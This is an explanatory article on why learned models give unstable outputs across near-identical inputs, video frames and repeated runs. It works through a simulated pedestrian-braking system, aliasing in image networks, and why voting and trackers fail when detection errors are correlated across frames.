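# Unstable outputs of learned models across similar inputs, video frames and repeated runs

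## What output instability is and where it enters a system

Output instability is a change in a learned model's output when the input is identical or differs only in ways that should not matter. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting a large set of internal numbers to fit examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such a model may find a pedestrian in one video frame and miss her in the next, although a person would see no difference between the two. Another may rate a skin lesion as harmless in one photograph and suspicious in another from the same visit. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, may answer yes to a question and later answer no to the same question.

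The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2023) define the opposite property, stability, as the extent to which a neural network's output stays the same when its inputs change. They add that a more stable network is less likely to change its output when the change in the input is only noise. This qualification is needed because a detector should change its output when a pedestrian steps into the road. A draft companion standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) restricts the term to input changes that the tester has specified beforehand. Neither definition covers a model that gives different answers to exactly the same input, although the draft recommends that developers assess the effect of new hardware or altered arithmetic when they deploy a network.

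### From camera to brake

A camera-based system that brakes for pedestrians contains most of the parts relevant to output instability. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents one such system in full. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator, and its settings provide real numbers for an example. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing a country road as a car approaches at 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK was designed for. The car covers 19.4 metres every second.

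SMIRK's camera delivers ten frames per second, so the car advances almost two metres from one frame to the next. The detector, the learned model at the front of the system, proposes rectangles, or boxes, in each frame that might enclose a person. It gives each box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A single-image detector scores every frame independently (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026, *Albireo*), so finding the pedestrian in one frame does not help it find them in the next.

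The system then compares each score with a threshold and discards the boxes that fall below it. Borg and colleagues set SMIRK's threshold at 0.448 to hold false alarms to about one in a thousand images. SMIRK therefore treats a box with a score of 0.46 as a pedestrian and discards one with a score of 0.44. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real pedestrians. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) notes that the same threshold gives different rates of misses and false alarms under blur, noise or fog.

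Several of the surviving boxes usually surround the same person. To remove the duplicates, the system measures the overlap between two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.5 as the typical threshold above which two boxes count as one object. Of the overlapping boxes with the same label, the system keeps the one with the highest score. Engineers call this step non-maximum suppression. Some recent detectors produce one box per object without it.

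At this point the system has a box around the pedestrian in one image, but no estimate of where she is going. A tracker links this box to boxes from earlier frames to form a track, which is used to estimate her direction and speed. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where the box should appear next, then corrects its estimate by comparing the prediction with the new detection. When no detection arrives, the filter can keep predicting, but with growing uncertainty.

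Trackers commonly treat a new track as tentative until the detector has found the object in enough recent frames. This rule, called track confirmation, prevents a false alarm that lasts one frame from triggering the brakes. Taherin and colleagues describe how it can also turn one missed detection into several frames in which the pedestrian is absent from the tracker's output. If the detector misses her once, a strict tracker may delete her confirmed track. When the detector finds her again, the tracker opens a new, tentative track and leaves her out of its output until that track has gathered enough detections.

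The planner, which decides how the car should move, now compares her track with the car's own path. It commonly uses the time to collision, which is the distance between the two divided by the speed at which they approach each other. SMIRK reacts when this time drops below four seconds, which at 70 km/h means about 78 metres from a pedestrian who is standing still. It takes this figure from radar and uses the camera only afterwards, though the order of the steps varies between designs. When SMIRK brakes, it always does so at full power. The system in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) uses laser scans instead of camera images, but it also links objects across successive scans, estimates their motion and produces a yes-or-no request for hard braking.

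Throughout this chain, the system compares graded quantities with fixed limits. It compares the score with the threshold, the overlap with 0.5, the count of recent detections with the confirmation rule, and the time to collision with four seconds. The margin is the distance between such a quantity and the value at which the decision would change. Small disturbances leave the decision unchanged when the margin is wide, but when it is narrow, a disturbance that nobody would notice in the picture can reverse the decision and give later steps a different description of the scene.

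### Flicker, flips and run-to-run variation

Suppose that the detector gives the pedestrian scores of 0.61, 0.46, 0.43, 0.47 and 0.58 in five successive frames. With SMIRK's threshold, it detects her in every frame except the third. This is called flicker. Detections appear or vanish between neighbouring frames, or labels change, for example from pedestrian to cyclist and back, while the scene hardly changes. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues describe it as a familiar trait of vision models, which recognise an object in one frame and fail on a near-identical one. Taherin and colleagues list partial occlusion, changes of light, motion blur and changes of apparent size among the triggers. Shankar and colleagues also mention reports that connect flickering labels with fatal collisions of autonomous vehicles. The obvious case to examine for this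 connection is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Shifting the second video frame, where her score is 0.46, sideways by one pixel might lower the score to 0.44. The decision would then change between two inputs that a person would call the same, which is called a prediction flip. Flicker is a sequence of such flips, but a flip can also occur without video, so the concept applies to photographs, medical scans and text as well. In their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC give the example of a network that labels an image "car" and ask whether the label stays the same when one arbitrary pixel changes. Their medical example is closer to ordinary practice, since two images of the same patient are never identical because the patient moves slightly or the light in the room changes.

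Outputs can also vary from run to run, so that passing the same frame through the same model twice gives two different scores. Some installations guarantee identical scores, but others do not, because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step. The sum (a + b) + c can therefore differ slightly from a + (b + c). *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the outputs of AI models, explains that the order of such sums can depend on how many requests a server processes together, which varies from moment to moment. The resulting differences are normally tiny, but they change the output if the margin is even smaller, as when a score lies almost exactly on the threshold. *Detectable by Design* (2026) describes the same effect in computer vision, where sums in no fixed order occasionally flip a non-maximum suppression decision. Many language model services also add variation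 deliberately by letting the model pick each next word partly at random.

### Instability and inaccuracy

In a single frame, a detector can miss an object that is present (a false negative) or report one that is not (a false positive). Accuracy figures summarise these errors over a whole test set, which can hide how they are distributed across frames. Each row of the table shows an imaginary detector's results for two pedestrians, A and B, who stand in plain view through four nearly identical frames.

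| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Share of pedestrians found | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B | 100% | right and stable |
| A | A | A | A | 50% | half wrong, stable |
| A | B | A | B | 50% | half wrong, unstable |
| none | none | none | none | 0% | wrong and stable |

The second and third detectors have the same average accuracy, but the second never detects B, while the third alternates between missing one pedestrian and missing the other. Tung and colleagues use cases like this to argue that finer accuracy statistics do not help either. Both detectors find one pedestrian in every frame, so even the spread of their accuracy across frames is the same (zero). To tell them apart, the tester has to know which pedestrian is which, and the usual labels for test images record only each object's location and type. When identities are available, Tung and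 colleagues compute a consistency score, which is the share of objects present in two neighbouring frames that the detector either finds in both or misses in both. The third detector scores 0% and the others score 100%.

The fourth detector is blind but still gets a full score, so a stability measure alone can't show that a detector works. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives a similar warning about labels, since a system that always assigns the same wrong traffic sign is perfectly consistent. Tung and colleagues do point out one practical advantage of stable errors. An engineer can investigate a detector more easily when it always misses the same objects than when it misses different ones each time.

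Most accuracy tests cannot reveal instability. Popular image datasets consist of unrelated pictures, so a detector is tested on each scene only once and there is no second output to compare with the first. Video shows the same scene repeatedly, but averaging accuracy over the frames discards their order. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 90 of 100 frames, at ten frames per second. If the ten misses are isolated, the system lacks a detection for only one frame at a time. If they are consecutive, it lacks one for a full second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres. The isolated misses produce more flicker, with twenty changes between seen and unseen rather than two, but a tracker that tolerates single-frame gaps would bridge all of them, so the number of changes is not a direct measure of danger.

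Borg and colleagues wrote both concerns into SMIRK's requirements. One requires 93% accuracy on pedestrians within 80 metres. Another requires that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, the detector miss any given pedestrian within that distance in at most one frame.

### From a wrong output to harm

Safety engineers distinguish errors from their consequences. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the probability depends partly on whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

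Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. The system might miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it might brake when it should not. They call the second hazard ghost braking, though drivers who complain about it more often call it phantom braking. They rated the missed pedestrian as more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake. The driver can do almost nothing about unwanted full braking. A detector can cause either hazard even when its outputs are stable, and unstable outputs do not always cause a hazard. For example, missing a pedestrian in a single frame at 80 metres has little effect if the next frames restore the detection and the tracker has kept the track.

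A test can also count a detection as an error when the system should act on it. In one of Borg and colleagues' examples, the detector's box around a real pedestrian overlaps her true outline by only 0.4. Their test of the model counts the box as a false positive because the required overlap is 0.5, but braking would still be the right response if she were on a collision course. They conclude that tests of the model on single frames cannot replace tests of the complete system.

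Designers therefore put further layers between the detector and the brake. Temporal smoothing combines the outputs of several frames by averaging, voting or filtering them into a steadier output. Hysteresis uses a higher threshold to switch a decision on than to switch it off. The road-works detector in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), for example, switches on at 0.7 and off at 0.45 to suppress flicker. Track confirmation makes the system wait for repeated detections before it acts. A plausibility check is a rule outside the model that flags or rejects outputs that are impossible given the previous ones, such as a pedestrian who jumps twenty metres in a tenth of a second. SMIRK has a related check based on physical common sense, which includes the rule that pedestrians do not fly. Waiting for more frames delays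 the decision, and Shankar and colleagues observe that smoothing works less well on live video than on recordings, where later frames are already available.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical analysis can prove what follows from stated assumptions, such as how long a voting rule must delay a decision, but it takes data to determine whether a real detector satisfies those assumptions. Benchmark experiments measure rates of flips and flicker, but only for the images and videos that the experimenters chose. Repeated runs on the same input isolate variation caused by the computation itself. In test-retest studies, researchers image the same patient twice within a short time and compare the model's two outputs, so the differences between the images are ones that occur in clinical practice.

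Such measurements cover only the model's output. Tests of filters and plausibility checks show which errors the next layer removes and which it lets through. Driving simulations show how the remaining errors affect steering and braking, though the results depend on how realistic the simulated world is. Crash investigators can reconstruct a chain of causes almost moment by moment, but a rate can't be calculated from a single event. Complaints and defect records cover many vehicles, yet a driver who reports phantom braking can rarely tell whether a flickering detection, a stray radar echo or something else caused it. In hazard analysis, engineers work out in advance which unstable outputs could lead to harm and under what conditions, but they need other evidence to estimate how often those conditions occur.

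## Theory: why a small change in the input can flip the output

When a detector's confidence score is close to a threshold, a small change in the score can push it across and change the output abruptly. A classifier that picks the label with the highest score has no fixed threshold, but its output can change just as abruptly. If "pedestrian" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 while "cyclist" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the label changes from "pedestrian" to "cyclist".

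### The flip condition

Let s(x) be the score for an image x and t the threshold, so that the margin is m = s(x) − t. Now change the image slightly, by an amount d that lists the change in every pixel value. The gradient, g, lists how steeply the score rises or falls with each pixel value. For small changes,

s(x + d) ≈ s(x) + g · d,

where g · d means multiplying each pixel's change by its slope and adding up the products. The detection disappears when the score falls by more than the margin:

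−g · d > m.

When a model chooses between labels, the margin is the gap between the winning label's score and a rival's, and the output flips as soon as any of these gaps closes. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) uses such a margin to study models that answer questions about images. It subtracts the log probability of the strongest rival answer from that of the winning answer.

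A narrow margin or a steep slope makes a flip easier, but the direction of the change matters too. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by one brightness level moves the score by a millionth. If they all change by one level in the most harmful direction, the score moves by 0.15. If each changes by one level in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.0004. Neither change is visible, but a test that searches for the worst change can find many more flips than one that applies random changes. Rounding inside the computer can also move the score slightly, even when the image is identical.

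Training cannot eliminate flips in a model that gives more than one label, even if the model is perfectly accurate. If a model labels one photograph "car" and another of the same size "truck", the first can be turned into the second by changing one pixel value by one brightness level at a time. The label must change at some step, and a person could not tell the images just before and after that step apart. But most of the intermediate images look like nothing a camera would record, so the practical question is how many real inputs lie close to a point where the label changes.

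### A score that hovers near the threshold

Suppose a pedestrian's score averages 0.52, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is then one standard deviation below the average, so if the noise follows a bell curve, the score falls below the threshold in 16% of frames. If the noise is also independent from frame to frame, the chance that two neighbouring frames give different results is 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or 27%. At 30 frames per second, the detection appears or disappears about eight times a second.

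The same calculation for other averages gives the following results.

| Average score | Frames missed | Neighbouring frames that differ | Changes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 98% | 4% | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 15 |
| 0.52 | 16% | 27% | 8 |
| 0.54 | 2% | 4% | 1.3 |
| 0.56 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.08 |

A better detector can therefore flicker more. Raising the average score from 0.46 to 0.50 lets the detector find the pedestrian in half the frames instead of 2%, but it also increases the output changes from 1.3 to 15 per second. The rates of change also depend on the noise being independent between frames. If the noise persists from one frame to the next, the detector still misses 16% of frames at an average of 0.52, but the misses come in longer runs and the output changes less often.

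Even a motionless scene produces such noise. Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, pointed a security camera at model cars and people and counted how many a widely used detector, YOLOv5, found in each frame. The detector gave identical results when given the same frame twice. Between neighbouring frames, however, the number of correct detections changed by up to 17.4% of the true number of objects. Bypassing video compression reduced this maximum to 13.0%, and adding a lamp that did not flicker reduced it to 8.7%. They attribute the remaining changes to the camera, which keeps adjusting its exposure and amplification to make the video pleasant to watch. These figures are the largest changes, not typical ones, and they depended on the equipment. Two other cameras filming one scene gave maxima of 13.1% and 4.4%.

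### Boxes that jump

Duplicate-box removal is a second step where a tiny change can have a large effect. Suppose two boxes surround the same pedestrian and share their top and side edges. One is 100 pixels tall and reaches her feet, and the other is 80 pixels tall and stops at her shins. Their overlap is 0.8, so the system keeps only the one with the higher score. If the taller box scores 0.61 and the shorter one 0.60 in one frame, and the scores swap in the next, the bottom edge of the reported box jumps by 20 pixels, even though neither box has moved and both scores are well above the threshold. A system that estimates distance from the point where the box meets the road would then place her farther away.

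The overlap rule can also change how many people the system reports. When two pedestrians walk past each other, their boxes may overlap by 0.49 in one frame and 0.51 in the next. With a limit of 0.5, the system reports two people in the first frame and one in the second.

### Downsampling and aliasing

Shifting an image by one pixel can change the output of a convolutional network, the dominant type of image model in the 2010s. These networks should in principle handle shifts well, because they slide the same small filters across the whole image, so the filter outputs move with the image. This holds until the network downsamples, which means keeping only some of the values, for example every second one, to save computation. The spacing between the positions it keeps is called the stride.

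*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example using max-pooling, a common step that here keeps the larger number in each pair of values. Max-pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place, each pair contains a 0 and a 1, so the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1 and its total doubles from 2 to 4.

The cause is aliasing, which also makes wheels in films appear to spin backwards. Samples spaced too far apart misrepresent fine detail as a different, coarser pattern. According to the sampling theorem, the samples must be at least twice as frequent as the finest repeating detail. Zhang uses the standard remedy from signal processing, blurring before discarding values. In his example, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They still differ, but both now add up to 3. Their averages are therefore equal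 too, and many networks average such values over the whole image before choosing a label.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) measured how often a one-pixel change to a photograph changes a network's top label. They tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 photographs, moving or enlarging each by one pixel in one of four ways. They didn't search for a harmful change to each image, as an attacker would. In the worst cases, the label changed for almost 30% of images, but these were shrunken photographs on a larger background, which looked unlike the training images. When they moved an ordinary crop by one pixel, the rate was about 5% to 14% for the networks whose figures they list. They also calculated that one network, InceptionResNetV2, downsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600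 is certain to leave its output unchanged.

Blurring helped slightly. In ResNet50, a standard network of the time, Zhang's strongest filter raised the share of image pairs that kept the same label under different shifts from 89.2% to 91.3%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information. In short clips with gradually changing noise, blur, weather or viewing angle, the share of successive frame pairs with different labels fell from 7.9% to 6.9%. When Azulay and Weiss later tested Zhang's networks on their shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of labels.

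Azulay and Weiss explain the remainder with another small example. A single bright point, blurred and downsampled, becomes 0, 4, 4, 0 in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 after a one-pixel shift. Both rows add up to 8. Networks then apply a nonlinear step, which in this case sets every value below 5 to zero. The first row now adds up to 0 and the second to 6. Blurring before downsampling cannot prevent this, because the nonlinear step comes afterwards. They also built a network without any downsampling, and shifts did not affect its output. It worked for tiny images but would take too much computation for large ones.

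### Vision transformers and foundation models

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, convert each patch into a list of numbers and then relate the patches to one another. Shifting the image by one pixel moves a column of pixels from every patch into its neighbour. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out that cutting an image into patches is mathematically a convolution with a stride as wide as the patch, so aliasing returns in a severe form. The output also depends on the shift because of the absolute position label on each patch and the usual method of relating patches to one another.

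Michaeli and Soudry replaced each of these parts in a transformer called XCiT-Small. The share of images whose label stayed the same after a random shift rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy barely changed (82.0% before and 81.8% after). Training time on the same machine rose from 69 to 487 hours. An alternative that adapts the sampling positions to the image kept the label the same for 100% of whole-pixel shifts but only 94.0% of half-pixel shifts, and real cameras can produce shifts that aren't whole pixels.

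Most of these figures come from shifts in which pixels leaving one side of the image reappear on the other. When a real camera turns, new scenery enters instead. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, therefore cut slightly different crops from larger photographs. The models they tested included DINOv2, a foundation model, meaning a model trained on a huge collection of data for reuse in many tasks. A random one-pixel shift left its label unchanged 97.6% of the time. They then used its internal description of each image to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. For 38% of images, at least one one-pixel shift led to a different picture. The margins are very narrow when choosing among 1,300 pictures of the same kind of object, so a small change in the description is enough to change the choice.

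The proposed remedy doesn't change the model. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the image, and only the best-scoring crop is passed to the model. Two shifted versions of an image usually share the same best-scoring crop, so the model usually receives identical input. With DINOv2, this reduced the 38% to about 5%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

Work from 2026 suggests that the position of the patch grid has a small effect on average accuracy. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, used DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, to label every pixel of street scenes. Averaging the outputs from four grid positions raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 52.9% to 53.5%, but took 4.2 times as long. Averaging over four ordinary shifts gave 53.2%, so about half of the gain did not depend on choosing the grid positions carefully.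 *What DINO saw* (2026) reports an even smaller effect for DINOv2. Rolling the image, so that pixels leaving one side re-enter on the other, lowered the overlap from 76.2% to 76.0%.

Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in such averages. When Wani and colleagues shifted images for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct in 27,944 trials. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, although 6.2% of all answers changed. Larger models were not more stable. Between the smaller and larger versions of Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 47% to 53%, but the share of images on which at least one alteration changed the answer rose from 47% to 67%. The alterations included misleading text written on the image. Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models have sharper decision boundaries. In the flip condition,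 a steeper slope would cancel the benefit of a wider margin, but they did not measure the slopes.

A small change can flip the output even when the margin is not narrow. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya ask a model whether a picture contains two monarch butterflies. Moving the picture two pixels to the left changes the answer from yes to no, and the probability swings widely instead of staying near 0.5. Part of the reason may be that a shift that looks small to a person can change pixel values a lot. Moving the image by one pixel can turn a black pixel beside a sharp edge white. The first-order formula assumes small changes in pixel values, so it can badly underestimate how much a shift changes the score.

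### How many real inputs lie near a boundary

The flip condition applies to one image at a time. To predict how often a camera's images will cause flips, we would need to know the margins, slopes and disturbances across everything the camera records, and the theory doesn't provide these. Azulay and Weiss found that even for one network, the flip rate depends on how closely a photograph resembles the training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of photographs that closely resembled them, but it changed the label of the least typical photographs nearly 30% of the time. They attribute this difference to how people take pictures. Almost all the Tibetan terriers in the training set, for example, are centred close-ups, so training on shifted copies teaches a network to ignore shifts in close-ups but not in a distant view of the same dog.

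Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's confidence in an answer and the stability of that answer when they altered the image. A tester could therefore use low confidence to look for unstable inputs, though the butterfly example shows why relying on confidence is risky.

A car on the road can't avoid the boundary entirely, because the score of a pedestrian too far away to detect starts below the threshold and has to cross it as the car approaches. If her average score rises by 0.1 per second, with the same independent noise of 0.02 and 30 frames per second as before, the output will change about seven times, on average, before the detection settles. This flicker would hardly matter to SMIRK at 150 metres, since at 70 km/h it reacts at about 78 metres, but at 60 metres the car should already be braking. Engineers have to measure where the flicker happens, because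 it depends on the detector, the light and the pedestrian's clothing.

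## Theory and data: why errors in successive frames defeat voting

An obvious remedy for flicker is majority voting across frames, a simple form of temporal smoothing. For example, a system might report a pedestrian if the detector finds her in at least three of the last five frames, so a single miss has no effect. The usual calculation of how well this works assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame does not change the chance of a miss in the next, but real detectors often violate this assumption.

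### The argument for voting

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. A five-frame vote fails if it misses her three, four or five times. There are ten ways to arrange three misses among five frames, five ways to arrange four and one way to arrange five. If the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

The vote therefore reduces the miss rate from 10% to 0.9%. The chance of missing her in all five frames is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

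Even with independent errors, voting helps only if the detector is right more often than wrong. The pedestrian whose score averaged 0.46 against a threshold of 0.5 was found in about 2% of frames. A five-frame vote would find her about 0.01% of the time, reducing the flicker only by discarding the few correct detections.

### The same miss rate with misses in runs

Now suppose the detector still misses 10% of frames, but 80% of misses are followed by another miss. This is a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. In the long run, the detector must enter the missed state as often as it leaves it. It leaves in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of frames, so the chance of a miss after a detection is 0.02 / 0.9, or about 2.2%.

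| | Independent misses | Misses in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate per frame | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a miss after a miss | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of a miss after a detection | 10% | 2.2% |
| Average length of a run of misses | 1.1 frames | 5 frames |
| Neighbouring frames that differ | 18% | 4% |
| Three or more misses in five frames | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| Five misses in five frames | 0.001% | 4.1% |

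Five misses in a row now have a probability of 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or 4.1%, about 4,100 times the figure for independent misses. The vote still fails 9.1% of the time, so it barely helps. Yet the second detector flickers less than a quarter as often as the first.

The gap widens for longer runs of misses. In a safety-case example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The probability of fourteen misses in a row is one in a hundred trillion if they are independent, but about one in 180 in the chain.

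### Measuring dependence

The first row of the table is the steady-state miss rate, the share of frames missed in the long run. The mean length of a run of misses describes how the misses are grouped. In the chain, this length is 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five frames, which is half a second at ten frames per second. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) used a miss rate and an average duration to generate runs of misses for driving simulations.

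Autocorrelation measures how strongly errors in one frame correlate with errors a given number of frames later. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if they always match. For neighbouring frames in a two-state chain, it equals the chance of a miss after a miss minus the chance of a miss after a detection, here 0.8 − 0.022 ≈ 0.78. For frames h apart, it is 0.78 to the power h, or about 0.08 at ten frames.

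These correlations determine the effective number of independent frames, which is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise estimate of the miss rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the standard formula for n observations,

n_eff = n / (1 + 2 Σ ρ(h)(1 − h/n)),

where ρ(h) is the autocorrelation at distance h and the sum runs from h = 1 to n − 1. For the chain, five frames are worth only 1.4 independent ones. In a long video the formula approaches n/8, so 10,000 frames measure the miss rate about as precisely as 1,250 independent frames would.

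A faster camera may not solve the problem. If a passing truck hides the pedestrian for half a second, a camera at 10 frames per second records five frames without her, and a camera at 30 records fifteen. The extra frames help against noise that changes from frame to frame, but they don't help while the truck blocks the view.

Runs of misses can also occur when the detector has no memory. Suppose it misses 1% of frames for nine pedestrians in ten, but 91% for the tenth, who wears dark clothes at night, and that each person's misses are independent from frame to frame. The overall miss rate is again 10%, yet the chance of five misses in a row is 6.2%, and a five-frame vote fails 9.9% of the time. In the Markov chain, a long enough vote would eventually work, since most frames in a long window contain a detection. For the tenth pedestrian, a longer vote is more likely to fail, because the detector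 misses her in most frames.

### Why misses come in runs

Frames are only a tenth of a second apart, so most conditions that cause an error in one are still present in the next. The pedestrian has the same pose and clothes, the same parked van hides her legs and the same low sun shines into the lens. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) divide such causes by how long they last. Poorly reflecting objects, gusts of rain and a blinding sun typically affect a sensor for a few seconds and make successive errors dependent. General weather lasts minutes or hours, and they treat it as a change in the overall error rate. Both appear as a run of errors in the few frames that a voting rule uses.

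Dirt on a lens can last for a whole trip, and a gap in the training data lasts until someone retrains the model. If the training images contained few people in wheelchairs, the detector may miss a wheelchair user in every frame as the vehicle approaches. Software later in the chain can make errors in successive frames more dependent on each other. *PEM* (2023), a paper on modelling perception errors, points out that a filter's previous state affects its later errors.

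### What voting achieves on real sequences

Some errors do last only one frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies frames where an object's score drops although its scores in the frames immediately before and after are at least 0.5. A vote over three frames would remove these misses.

Two experiments with real image sequences show how much voting helps overall. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, used a German collection of traffic-sign images taken as a car approached each sign. They added rain, darkness, dirt, a steamed-up lens and other defects, and tested a classifier on series of ten images. It mislabelled 7.89% of the individual images. Voting over the classifier's outputs up to each image reduced the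 average error to 5.57%, and the error at the tenth image was 3.69%. Part of the improvement by the tenth image came from the sign appearing larger as the car approached.

This gain is useful and requires no extra sensor. But if errors at a rate of 7.89% were independent, a ten-image vote would be wrong at most 0.06% of the time. Groß and colleagues attribute the dependence between errors to conditions that stay constant or change slowly. Their experiment introduced some of this dependence, because they kept most of the artificial defects the same throughout a series, as dirt on a real lens would be.

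Feng, Hamilton-Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications*, tested voting on video from a continuous walk. They built a system to warn blind pedestrians of construction sites, and a volunteer wore its camera for half a mile through Brooklyn, past eight sites. The system classified 86.3% of 14,886 frames correctly. Voting over 10 frames raised this to 89%, and over 50 frames (about 1.7 seconds of video) to 91%, but voting over 100 frames brought no further gain.

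The system missed 23% of the frames that showed a site and raised a false alarm in 10% of the others. Even at the higher rate, independent errors would make a 50-frame vote wrong only about four times in 100,000, far below the 9% measured. Dependence between errors explains only part of the difference, since a vote also reacts late when the walker enters or leaves a site. With eight sites and a delay of 25 frames at each end, the late reactions could account for about 400 of the roughly 1,340 remaining errors.

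Feng and colleagues found several causes of error that persist across many frames. The image blurred whenever the walker made a sharp turn. Graffiti covered a construction wall that the system would normally recognise by its plain colour. The system also reported a site that was on the other side of a narrow street, or unused barricades stacked by the kerb. Voting across frames can correct errors during a short turn, but not those along a long graffiti-covered wall.

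### Uncertainty wrappers

A system that votes may also need to estimate how likely the result is to be wrong. Groß and colleagues do this with an uncertainty wrapper, a separate program around the model. Their basic wrapper uses a decision tree to group images by conditions such as rain and darkness. It estimates the probability of an error in each group by taking the error rate measured on separate data and adding an allowance for chance.

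The simplest way to combine these estimates over time is to multiply them. If each of three frames has a 10% chance of error, the product is 0.1%. Multiplication is correct only if the errors are independent and the vote fails only when every frame is wrong. Two alternatives are to take the lowest or the highest estimate. Groß and colleagues' time-series-aware wrapper instead learns from past series how often the voted result was wrong. It uses the number of earlier outputs that agree with the vote, the length of the series, the number of different labels that have appeared and the total certainty of the agreeing outputs.

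They compared the methods by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. They also measured overconfidence, the part of this score that comes from underestimating the risk of error. Lower values are better for both.

| Way of combining uncertainty | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
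| Take the lowest | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Take the highest | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Time-series-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Multiplying gave a better Brier score than taking the highest estimate, but it was about 10,000 times as overconfident. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would have preferred multiplying, the more dangerous method.

The time-series-aware wrapper assigned its lowest error probability, 0.72%, to 65.9% of cases, at a confidence level of 99.9%. Adding only the length of the series did not improve the estimates. Adding both the share of agreeing outputs and the accumulated certainty was enough to achieve the best score. These results depend on the calibration data resembling later use. If a new type of sign confuses the classifier in the same way in every frame, the outputs agree, and the wrapper may wrongly treat that agreement as evidence that they are correct.

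### Trackers that count repeated evidence twice

Trackers, like votes, can wrongly treat errors in successive frames as independent. Many trackers estimate the probability that an object exists and update it after each detection or miss. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a distant car that a detector found for some time, missed for three frames and then found again. If the tracker had put the probability that the car existed at 99.9% before the misses, and assumed independent misses at a rate of 5%, the three misses would have reduced that probability to 11%. Under that assumption, three misses in a row are less likely than the car having gone.

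Motro and Ghosh gave each object an extra hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", that tends to persist between frames. The tracker can then attribute the misses to a period in which the car is hard to detect. In their example, the probability that the car exists falls only to 87.5%.

False detections can be just as persistent. In another scene, the detector misidentified a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles as a single car in several successive frames, with a confidence of only about 0.15 each time. But under Motro and Ghosh's illustrative assumptions, a tracker that treats four such detections as independent calculates a 99.8% probability that a car is there. Track confirmation, which waits for more detections before acting, provides little protection if the same objects cause all of them.

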